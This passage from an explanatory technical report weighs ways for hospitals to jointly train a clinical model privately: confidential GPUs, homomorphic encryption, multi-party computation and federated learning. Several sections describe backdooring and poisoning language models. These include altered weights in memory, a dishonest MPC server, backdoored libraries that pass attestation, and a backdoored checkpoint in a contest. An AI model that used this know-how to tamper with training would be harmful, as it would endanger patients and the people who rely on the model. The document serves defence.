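If every check passes, the key server encrypts the data keys with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine has the matching private key, so only it can unlock the data keys and use them to decrypt the notes. It then checks the notes against the signed root and starts training.

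The hospitals should build the approved image themselves and calculate the measurement they expect. If they copy the measurement from the operator's first report, they will approve whatever the operator was running that day. They also need to cover settings stored outside the image, because if the training program reads its learning rate from a file on the operator's disk, the operator can ruin the run without changing any measurement.

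### Which links are encrypted

Data is exposed whenever it travels between chips. PCIe connects the processor to the GPUs, and NVLink connects the GPUs to one another. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system and can tap both links. They trust only what is inside the processor and GPU packages.

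In current systems, a GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Instead, the driver encrypts the data with AES-GCM and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. The operator can see the buffer but can't read the data in it, and any change to the data there makes the authentication check fail. The commands the processor sends to the GPU are encrypted too. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, the hardware also encrypts traffic over NVLink.

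"Encrypted in use" is a loose description, because the chips still calculate on unencrypted numbers. Lee and colleagues treat the GPU's memory as safe because it sits inside the same package as the processor cores. The protection also ends when data leaves the virtual machine, so the training program has to encrypt and sign each checkpoint before writing it to the operator's disk.

### What this stops and what it misses

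A confidential virtual machine is designed to stop a cloud administrator from reading the notes during training or changing the weights in memory. The operator can still switch the machine off or supply an old encrypted dataset, which could go unnoticed if nobody checks the version. The operator can also watch the timing and size of messages, since NVIDIA's confidential mode is not designed to stop such side channels, as Lee and colleagues point out.

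The hardware, like a signature, doesn't detect bad data, so the virtual machine will train on any notes that were already poisoned at intake.

Approved code can also be insecure. Attestation identifies software by its hash, so a backdoored library that was already in the image when the hospitals approved it will pass every time. An approved image that allows remote logins is nearly as bad, because anyone with the password can work from inside the protected area. The hospitals should remove remote login and have someone other than the image's author review the code.

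### Why firmware matters

Checking a model file when it loads does not protect the copy in memory afterwards. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this in October 2026, in research that its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as a partnership with NVIDIA. The researchers altered the weights of a running model and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the attack took less than a minute and gave users no sign that anything had changed.

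International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a component with enough privileges can alter the model in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed". Many components have such privileges, and Geller lists firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices among the layers that control a running model. The article suggests a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software packages, which would be much harder to notice than bad medical advice.

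*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attack requires access to either the data processing unit (a programmable network card) or the baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing the server remotely). The relevant security settings must also be off. Two outside hardware experts found the results credible. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

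Eclypsium's demonstration shows how much an ordinary server depends on settings that customers never see. It does not show that anyone can break a correctly configured confidential virtual machine, which is designed to keep devices such as network cards out of its private memory. Eclypsium altered models that were answering questions. The same access during training could do more lasting damage, because the training program would save the altered weights in the next checkpoint and sign them as genuine.

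Attestation lets the hospitals check some of these hidden settings, but only for components that the attestation report covers. The report normally covers the processor's security firmware and the GPU's firmware, but not the management controller. Leaving out the controller is acceptable if the hardware actually keeps it out of protected memory.

In December 2026, Google and Anthropic said their AI models had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the standard start-up firmware on most servers. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw can let attackers bypass Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only signed software start, and that manufacturers are still releasing updates. A confidential virtual machine doesn't rely on the host's Secure Boot, but it has its own start-up firmware, often built from the same open-source code.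 The hospitals should check whether their image needs the fix. Applying the fix will change the image's measurement, so they will have to approve it again.

### How much it slows training

GPUs that train a model together exchange results at every step, and in confidential mode they must encrypt each exchange. Two studies report very different overheads for this encryption.

| Study | GPUs and encryption | Training job | Time compared with unprotected training |
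|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated in software | Average of the models tested | 8.68 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated in software | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated in software | GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, in hardware | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 1.13 times (15.8 s against 13.95 s per step) |
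| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, in hardware | Same model, FP8 | 1.24 times (18.0 s against 14.5 s) |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, in hardware | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 1.11 times (2.40 s against 2.16 s) |

(A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The formats bf16 and FP8 store numbers in 16 and 8 bits.)

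Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. At each step the GPUs add up their gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, it takes *n* − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and another *n* − 1 to share the totals. In each round a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another, which makes 4(*n* − 1) operations. Because the software sends the gradients in *k* separate batches, the total for each training step is

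4*k*(*n* − 1)

On four GPUs, each batch takes 12 operations. The small image model ResNet-50 needs 5 batches, or 60 operations, while GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 batches, or 1,704 operations. Small batches normally save time because the GPUs can send one batch while calculating the next. With encryption, the overhead of each batch outweighs that saving.

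Larger batches therefore reduce the slowdown considerably. Lee and colleagues made 16 times fewer transfers, and each took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt, so total encryption time fell by about 90%. They report that this reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold. But they also say that tuning made the run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of about 5.7-fold, so the 3.03 figure is uncertain.

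A bigger limitation is that the researchers had to emulate the encryption, because NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training. They wrote their own encryption programs to run on the GPUs and compared the timings with those of a real H100 in confidential mode. The timings differed by an average of about 1.3% for language models and 16% for image models. But this test used a single GPU, so it did not validate the emulation of gradient exchange between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

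In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested real hardware encryption by running each job twice on the same machine and disks, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. With it on, calculations within each GPU ran at almost full speed, and the extra time came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs, by about 11% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer.

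Hardware encryption is probably the main reason Asad and Grunseid's slowdown is so much smaller, since the GPUs in the emulation had to spend their own computing time on encryption. The workloads also differed. Lee and colleagues gave each GPU one GPT-2-XL example at a time, so the GPUs did little calculation relative to the time each exchange took. Asad and Grunseid trained much larger models and divided them between the GPUs in other ways. Their figures are the better guide for a single machine with current GPUs.

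The figures also come from interested parties, since both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. The paired runs, detailed equipment list and inclusion of the poor FP8 result make the results easier to trust. Still, the paper's summary gives a training overhead of 10% to 13%, which leaves out FP8. FP8 was slower than bf16 in this test even without encryption, so a developer with a similar job would have no reason to choose it. The study covers three training setups on one machine, excludes start-up and attestation time, and assumes the hardware is secure.

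Neither study measured training across several machines, which the largest models need. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor and then to the second GPU. The link between each processor and its GPU is a likely bottleneck, because Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted copying to a GPU reached about 10 gigabytes per second at best and did not speed up with more processor threads. A new standard called TDISP should let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but Asad and Grunseid's test system did not yet support it.

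The hospitals can avoid most of this overhead because one GPU is enough to train their model, so there would be no NVLink traffic to encrypt. A common estimate for the number of operations in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a note has about 500 tokens, three passes over a million notes come to 1.5 billion tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁸ operations for their one-billion-parameter model. At 550 trillion operations per second, the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured for the dense model in confidential mode, one B200 would need about four and a half hours. A small model will probably run less efficiently, but even at a third of that speed, training would take 14 hours.

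Confidential mode still adds some overhead on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. When they used one GPU to answer prompts, standard software lost 34% to 39% of its speed, but software adapted to confidential mode lost less than 1% in most tests. They did not measure training on one GPU, so the hospitals should run a short trial. Debugging is also likely to be harder, because confidential mode turns off the usual tools for timing and profiling the GPU.

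### The physical attacks of 2025

A GPU's memory is inside its package, but a server processor's main memory is on separate modules that plug into the circuit board. The processor encrypts what it writes there. To keep large memories fast, chip makers chose a light form of encryption, in which the same data written to the same location always produces the same encrypted result. It also cannot reliably detect when someone has put back old encrypted data. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit these weaknesses by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

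| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reads and changes protected data on Intel; defeats attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracts the machine's attestation key |
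| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracts attestation keys from current servers |

SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail matters most for AI training because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and affects TDX, which Asad and Grunseid used.

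The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. That rules out most hackers but not a dishonest data-centre technician, a previous owner of the machine or a government that can compel access to the building. The TEE is also supposed to keep out the cloud operator, which has both kinds of access.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single data leak. An attacker can use it to sign a false report that the approved image is running in a TEE when it is running on an ordinary computer. The hospitals' key server would accept the signature and measurements as valid and send the data keys. One compromised server could therefore endanger customers who have never used it, if their key servers accept any genuine Intel or AMD machine.

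NVIDIA's attestation is also affected, although nobody extracted a key from a GPU. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but the hospitals rely on the processor's report to show that the approved virtual machine is using it. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can pair it with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could use this to run AI workloads without protection while customers believed the workloads were protected.

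Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said that physical security reduces the risk. The position is defensible as a description of the design, since stronger memory encryption would reduce speed and use more memory, but it is less satisfactory for a customer who bought the product to avoid trusting the cloud company. Lee and colleagues use a threat model in which the hardware should withstand someone tapping the links to the GPUs, yet the processor makers do not promise this for the links to memory.

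### Checking where the machine is

If the hardware can't withstand physical attacks, customers need some assurance about who can get near it. An attestation report can identify the processor that signed it, so the key server can check that processor against a list of machines in known data centres instead of approving every genuine processor. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of confidential-computing companies and projects, is building a public list of this kind, in which members vouch for where each machine is.

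A list like this would block a forged report signed with a key from an unlisted server, such as one in someone's home. It would not help if an insider extracted the key from a listed machine. The customer no longer has to trust everyone who owns a server, but still has to trust the people who maintain the list to check locations honestly and recheck them when machines move.

The hospitals can limit the damage from a forged report by restricting key releases. They expect one training run, so the key server should release the keys once, at an agreed time, and require two officers to approve any further request. A copied attestation key leaves no trace in the victim's records, so an unexpected request may be the hospitals' only warning.

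For data this sensitive, an established cloud company with guarded buildings is safer than an unknown company with cheap GPUs, even if both offer the same confidential mode. If the hospitals have a secure server room and can afford a GPU, training there would remove the need for an outside operator.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no physical access

Some attacks on TEEs work through software alone. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host interfere with programs inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released a fix, and because the attestation report includes firmware versions, the hospitals can refuse to send keys to a machine without it, as long as someone keeps the minimum versions the key server requires up to date.

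Other researchers have attacked GPU memory with Rowhammer, a technique that changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two teams that used it to take full control of the host computer through NVIDIA's Ampere-generation graphics cards. These attacks work only if the IOMMU, which restricts the memory that devices can reach, is off, as it is by default. In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported a further attack on the RTX A6000, an Ampere card, that succeeds even with error correction, the usual defence against changed bits.

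These cards are older than the H100 and don't have the confidential mode described here, so the attacks don't show that this mode is broken. The attacks are still relevant to any hospital that trains on a workstation it already owns. Such a hospital should turn on the IOMMU and avoid sharing the GPU with users it doesn't trust.

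## Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout

Hospitals that don't want to depend on a chip maker can use cryptography to keep their notes unreadable even during calculations. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers without having the key. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a random-looking piece of every number and calculate on the pieces together. Neither method needs special hardware, but both are far slower than a TEE. They can make training a thousand or even a hundred thousand times slower, while confidential GPUs added 11% to 24% to training time in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

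### Adding and multiplying without the key

A toy scheme with the secret key 1,001 shows how a server can calculate on numbers it can't read. To encrypt a digit, the owner adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

| Step | Ciphertext (encrypted value) | Remainder | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|
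| Owner encrypts 3 as 3 + 20 + 52 × 1,001 | 52,075 | 23 | 3 |
| Owner encrypts 2 as 2 + 10 + 37 × 1,001 | 37,049 | 12 | 2 |
| Server adds the ciphertexts | 89,124 | 35 | 5 |
| Server multiplies the ciphertexts | 1,929,326,675 | 276 | 6 |

The random multiples of 10 are called noise. Without them, an attacker who knew a few of the digits could work out the key. But noise grows slowly with addition and quickly with multiplication. If the server multiplies the last result by an encrypted 1 whose remainder is 11, the remainder should be 3,036. That is larger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves 33, and the owner reads 3 instead of 6.

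Real schemes use very large polynomials instead of small whole numbers, but they have the same problem. The usual choice for machine learning is CKKS, which packs thousands of decimal numbers into one ciphertext and treats a little noise as rounding error. Each ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up.

When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap the ciphertext, which means running the decryption procedure in encrypted form with an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same number, with room for more multiplications. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (*Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, 2026) trace this idea to Craig Gentry's work in 2009 and say it still takes heavy computation. For classification alone, their own system needed 8.86 seconds per image and 99 gigabytes of memory on a batch of 512 small images.

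### Replacing softmax

Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, so many functions that language models use can't be computed exactly. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Software normally subtracts the largest score first to prevent overflow. An encrypted computation has to approximate the exponentials, the division and the search for the largest score, which uses many levels.

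Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, avoid softmax in attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token draws on the others. One of the replacements they test is a Gaussian kernel:

weight = exp( −‖*q* − *k*‖² / (2√*d*) )

Here *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that represent two tokens. The formula needs no maximum and no division by an encrypted total. The exponent is never positive, so the weight stays between 0 and 1, where a polynomial can approximate it closely. FELID also evaluates functions like this one during bootstrapping, which saves a separate step. Other functions are still difficult, such as layer normalisation, which rescales numbers between layers. It needs about 20 levels when only 12 are available, so it requires two extra bootstraps.

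A polynomial that closely matches a function on one interval can be very inaccurate outside it. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) saw one run diverge after ten iterations because they had approximated a square root only between 0 and 10. In ordinary training, an engineer would notice the problem and widen the interval, but a server working on encrypted values can't detect it.

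Zhou and colleagues prove that training with polynomials can still get close to the right answer. After enough steps, the model's loss (its measure of error) exceeds the best possible loss by at most

2*α* + (*ρ* + *ζ*)² / (2*μ*)

where *α* is the largest gap between the true loss and its polynomial version, *ζ* is the largest gap between their gradients, and *μ* is the minimum curvature of the true loss. More training reduces *ρ*, although halving it takes four times as many steps. It doesn't reduce *α* or *ζ*, so beyond some point only a better polynomial helps. To keep values inside the interval, the researchers add a penalty that rises steeply as the weights approach a size limit.

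The proof requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, as in some simple one-layer classifiers. It doesn't cover neural networks, so FELID relies on experiments instead. Even the simple models are slow to train. With standard 128-bit security, one training step on about 100 images took roughly 350 seconds on 50 processor threads, for a model that only distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s.

### What FELID's 650 seconds cover

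FELID takes 650 seconds to run one fine-tuning step on one batch of 16 inputs, each 128 tokens long, using one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Zhang and colleagues describe this as completing fine-tuning, but it is not a whole training run. The time includes the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and bootstrapping took about 407 of the 650 seconds. The model is a two-layer version of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, and the step updates only the final classifier and some small add-on matrices.

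Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly. With the Gaussian kernel, the average score on three language tasks fell from 0.750 to 0.746, and with the other kernel tested, it fell from 0.755 to 0.736.

Zhang and colleagues measured FELID's eightfold speedup against the previous best method, which they reprogrammed with their own software library and ran on the same GPU, where a step took 5,238 seconds. This compares the two algorithms fairly. But the earlier team's proprietary library runs the slowest basic operations roughly 3.5 to 8 times faster than Zhang's, even on a consumer graphics card, so FELID's advantage over the original system may be much smaller.

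Zhang and colleagues don't time the same step without encryption, but they report that 500,000 steps of unencrypted preparatory training took 30 to 60 minutes, or about 4 to 7 milliseconds per step. By that measure, encryption makes training about 90,000 to 180,000 times slower. The ratio is only approximate because the preparatory stage trained different parts of the model, but counting operations gives a similar result. The two layers have about 14 million weights, so the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 170 billion operations per step. A GPU running at 50 trillion operations per second would finish them in about 3.5 milliseconds.

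The ten hospitals' job comes to 1.5 billion tokens. FELID handles 2,048 tokens per step, so one H200 would need about 15 years for the two-layer model. The hospitals' billion-parameter model has about 70 times as many weights and would need more than a thousand years if time grew in proportion. Larger batches would hardly help, since going from 16 inputs to 64 reduced the time per input by only 10%. A confidential GPU could probably do the job within a day.

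### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multi-party computation begins by splitting each number into random shares, one for each server, so that each server receives only random numbers. Suppose numbers wrap round after 99, so that 142 becomes 42. To split 42, a hospital sends a random number, 77, to server A and sends 65 to server B, because 77 + 65 = 142. It splits 15 into 30 and 85 in the same way.

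To add the two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 107, which becomes 7, and server B gets 150, which becomes 50. The results sum to 57, which is 42 + 15, and the servers don't need to communicate.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two hidden numbers *x* and *y* includes terms that combine A's share of one with B's share of the other. The servers can't exchange those shares without revealing the numbers. A common solution is for a helper to choose random numbers *a* and *b*, calculate their product *c*, and give each server shares of all three. The servers then reveal only *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random, and use them to calculate shares of

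*x·y* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)·*b* + (*y* − *b*)·*a* + (*x* − *a*)·(*y* − *b*)

For example, take *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 13 and *b* = 25. Then *c* is 325, which wraps round to 25. The formula gives 25 − 175 − 234 + 126 = −258, which wraps round to 42.

Each multiplication needs a new set of random numbers and another exchange of messages. Servers can send many messages together, but they have to finish each layer of a neural network before starting the next, so the speed depends largely on the connection between the servers.

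Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, used secure multi-party computation to train a small neural network to detect a viral infection from blood-cell measurements. With two servers and a helper, 20 passes over data from 14 donors took about 1,200 seconds on a 5-gigabit connection and 2,700 seconds on a 1-gigabit one. Accuracy on groups of cells was 72.7%, against 72.1% for ordinary training, though six test donors are too few to show a small difference. An earlier system using homomorphic encryption was reported to take about 1,550 seconds on a 1-gigabit connection, with ten data holders sharing the work. It had to leave out parts of the neural network that are hard to compute under encryption, and its accuracy was only 63.3%.

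Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, tested a neural network with about 90,000 weights. Two servers on a local network took 6.49 seconds to train it on a batch of 500 images. According to their review, this kind of training can be up to about a thousand times slower than ordinary training.

### Hidden data can still be changed

Zhang and colleagues assume a server that may try to learn about the data but follows the protocol. A server that broke the protocol could skip half the batches, change the learning rate or return weights from a different run, and the result would still decrypt normally. Hashing the encrypted dataset would show what the hospitals sent, but not what the server did with it.

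Authenticated encryption catches any change to a ciphertext. Homomorphic encryption can't do this in the same way, because it is designed to let the server change ciphertexts. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to 52,075 turns the hidden 3 into a 4. A server could reverse every sepsis label by subtracting each encrypted label from 1, without learning any of the labels.

Encryption also hides poisoned data from the server, just as it does from a storage company's scanners. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) point out in *HE-OFT* that a server working on ciphertexts can't inspect or compare the values, so it can't choose how to combine contributions based on what they contain. Screening the notes before encryption doesn't help if the hospital doing the screening is dishonest.

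Splitting the key gives a dishonest server another way to cheat. The ten hospitals would want to split it so that none could decrypt the others' notes alone, and they would then decrypt results together. Kanpak and colleagues prove that an arrangement like this needs an honest server. A dishonest one could submit an encrypted piece of the model in place of the expected result, and the hospitals couldn't tell the difference before helping to decrypt it. To guard against this, someone else could repeat the server's calculation and compare the output bit for bit, or the server could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which a later section covers.

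Basic multi-party protocols have a similar weakness. In simulations, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues found that a server that breaks the protocol's rules can plant a backdoor with little visible loss of accuracy (*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, 2025).

### The price of catching a cheating server

Stronger multi-party protocols can catch this. In one approach, the servers hold shares of a secret key *k* that none of them has in full. For every hidden number *x*, they hold shares of both *x* and *k·x*. A server that alters its share of *x* can't work out the matching change to *k·x* without *k*, so a later check fails and the servers stop. The check doesn't detect notes that were poisoned before the hospital shared them.

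The running time depends on how many servers might cheat. *CryptDough* (2026) reports times for a health-data analysis that includes classifying 64 X-rays over a wide-area network. Capano and colleagues timed the generation of random noise to protect privacy, also over a wide-area network. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) reports times for checking how a small neural network responds to altered inputs.

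| Job | Assumes no cheating | Catches cheating if most servers are honest | Catches cheating even if most servers are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CryptDough*, health-data analysis | Under 5 minutes | 18 minutes | Just over 1 hour |
| Capano and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 18.6 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 107 seconds |
| *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* | 183 seconds | Not reported | 586 seconds |

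An honest majority is therefore very valuable, and the hospitals could improve their chances of having one by using three servers run by unrelated organisations. Communication also rose in the robustness test, from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes, and the times exclude preparatory work. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) reports over 285 gigabytes of preparatory data for protection against a dishonest majority, in a job that only combined updates to a small model. None of these tests trained a neural network, so the multiples are only a rough guide to training.

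### Jobs small enough to be practical

Multi-party training is already reasonable for small models, especially if the data owners do most of the computation themselves first. Each hospital could use a public language model on its own premises to turn every note into a list of 768 numbers, then split those numbers between two servers to train a small sepsis classifier. These inputs are about the same size as the 784-pixel images that Capano and colleagues used. At 6.49 seconds per 500 notes, three passes over a million notes would take about 11 hours.

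That estimate assumes a fast local network, but servers run by separate organisations will probably be in different buildings. *CryptDough*'s analysis took up to five times as long over a wide-area network as over a local one. At that rate, the hospitals' job would take a little over two days. Protection against cheating would add more time.

Kanpak and colleagues use homomorphic encryption more sparingly because they consider encrypted training impractical at their scale. Each participant trains on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only the change to the final layer. The server combines these changes once, and nobody decrypts the combined layer. Accuracy on five tasks was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a participant training alone. However, each prediction takes about one to four minutes, even with a GPU. That might be acceptable for reviewing a few difficult cases, but not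 for a sepsis alarm on a ward.

If the hospitals let every participant see the combined model, they need to hide only their individual updates. The server then only has to calculate a sum, which takes far less computation.

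## Training where the data is held

Federated learning avoids the huge amount of computation needed to train on encrypted data, because each hospital trains on readable notes on its own premises. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, which hold private photos and text their owners type.

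### One round of federated averaging

The coordinator starts a round by sending the current model to some or all of the participants. Each one trains the model on its own data for an agreed number of passes and returns the new weights (or the update, which amounts to the same thing). The coordinator then takes a weighted average:

*w*(new) = Σ (*n_k* / *n*) · *w_k*

where *w_k* is the set of weights from participant *k*, *n_k* is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total across all participants.

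Suppose three hospitals hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 notes, and one of the model's weights is currently 1.0. After local training, the hospitals return 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for that weight. The new value is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.04. The coordinator repeats this for every weight. In the ten-hospital project, each hospital has 100,000 notes, so each counts for a tenth of the average. The coordinator can't see the notes, so it has to rely on the *n_k* each hospital reports.

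If each participant took one training step on all its data, averaging their weights would give the same result as one step of central training on the pooled data. But the participants would have to exchange weights after every step. Federated averaging lets them take many steps between exchanges, and McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100.

Every participant has to start the round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the averaged model performed very poorly. When the two models started from the same weights, the averaged model did better on the full dataset than either model alone.

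### Phones, institutions and peers

Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning on phones. In each round, hundreds to thousands of phones download the model, train it and upload their updates, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). A phone can typically take part only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and many drop out partway. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit on model size at about 10 to 20 million parameters. The hospitals' model is at least 50 times larger. For large models, Google plans to move the training from phones to attested servers, which a later section covers.

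Federated learning is easier for a group of hospitals, because its members have capable computers, stay online and know one another. *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends giving each participant its own certificate. The coordinator can then reject anyone without one and record who took part in each round and who dropped out.

Participants can also train without a coordinator. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) proposes a scheme in which each participant alternates between several training steps and several exchanges with its neighbours. Suppose four hospitals in a ring hold the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, and each replaces its value with the average of its own and its two neighbours'. After one exchange they hold 2.67, 2.67, 0 and 2.67, and after two they hold 2.67, 1.78, 1.78 and 1.78. Further exchanges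 bring the values closer to 2, the true average, but each one adds traffic. There is no central server for an attacker to take over, but neighbours see one another's updates, and there is no obvious place to check or log the combined model.

### Large models trained over the internet

Separate operators have used a similar method to pool computing power. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each of *M* operators trains a copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, and the coordinator then calculates the average change:

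Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ*(old) − *θ_m*)

Here *θ*(old) is the set of weights at the start of the round and *θ_m* is the set operator *m* ends with. If the coordinator subtracted Δ from the old weights, it would get the plain average. DiLoCo adds momentum, so changes in a consistent direction build up from round to round, which gives a much better model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that operators can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss in performance.

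The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 machines to help train an existing model by reinforcement learning, with most of them generating answers for the model to learn from. It then trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional central cluster. Other groups have since attempted larger models over the internet:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Training between exchanges | Time per exchange |
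|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sets of 8 H100s | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 sets of 8 or more B200s per round | 20 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 100 minutes | 22 minutes |

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join the training run, and at least 70 participants contributed. The model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%), but trailed it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%). LLaMA-2-70B was trained on different data, and nearly twice as much of it, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much training over the internet hurts performance. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been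 pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

No single GPU in the Orion-100B run could hold the whole model, so the developers split each of three copies across 16 GPUs, which had to pass intermediate results over the internet throughout training. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one building. The model was trained on only a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B, so the run shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good model.

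A third design does not use averaging. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from June to August 2026, in which participants repeatedly tried to improve the current best checkpoint. A new checkpoint replaced the whole model if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. A backdoored checkpoint could therefore have won if it also predicted text well enough.

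Training runs over the internet are still small compared with those of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models at the time. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, assuming the usual six per parameter per token. That total is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier internet runs.

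The hospitals can also learn little about privacy from these projects. Covenant-72B's participants downloaded public web text, so the aim was to share computing power rather than to keep data with its owners.

### What changes for an attacker

In the ten-hospital project, an intruder who breaks into one hospital can reach 100,000 notes instead of a million, but there are ten hospitals to break into. If each had a 2% chance of an intrusion during the project, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. A single intrusion could be enough to poison the model, since the 1,000 or so poisoned examples that Pallakonda and colleagues needed are only 1% of one hospital's notes. Averaging reduces the weight of the affected hospital's update to a tenth, and the next section covers how much protection that gives.

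Nobody can inspect all the data, which makes some attacks harder to notice. An attacker who plants the same passage 100 times at each of ten hospitals has planted 1,000 copies, but each hospital sees only its own 100. The hospitals could look for shared passages by comparing hashes made with a secret key that only they hold. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. Any hospital could also use the key to test guesses about the others' notes.

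Each hospital should still sign a Merkle root for its own notes and give the others a copy, so that it can't substitute a different dataset after a dispute without the others noticing. The root doesn't show that the hospital trained on those notes. A later section covers that problem.

The coordinator never holds the notes, but it controls the combined model. It could send different models to different hospitals, which the hospitals can detect by comparing hashes of the models they receive. It could also add its own change to the average, which they can detect only by repeating the calculation. Each participant in Covenant-72B routinely does this by downloading the selected updates and computing the new model itself, although a validator still chooses which updates to include.

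### What an update gives away

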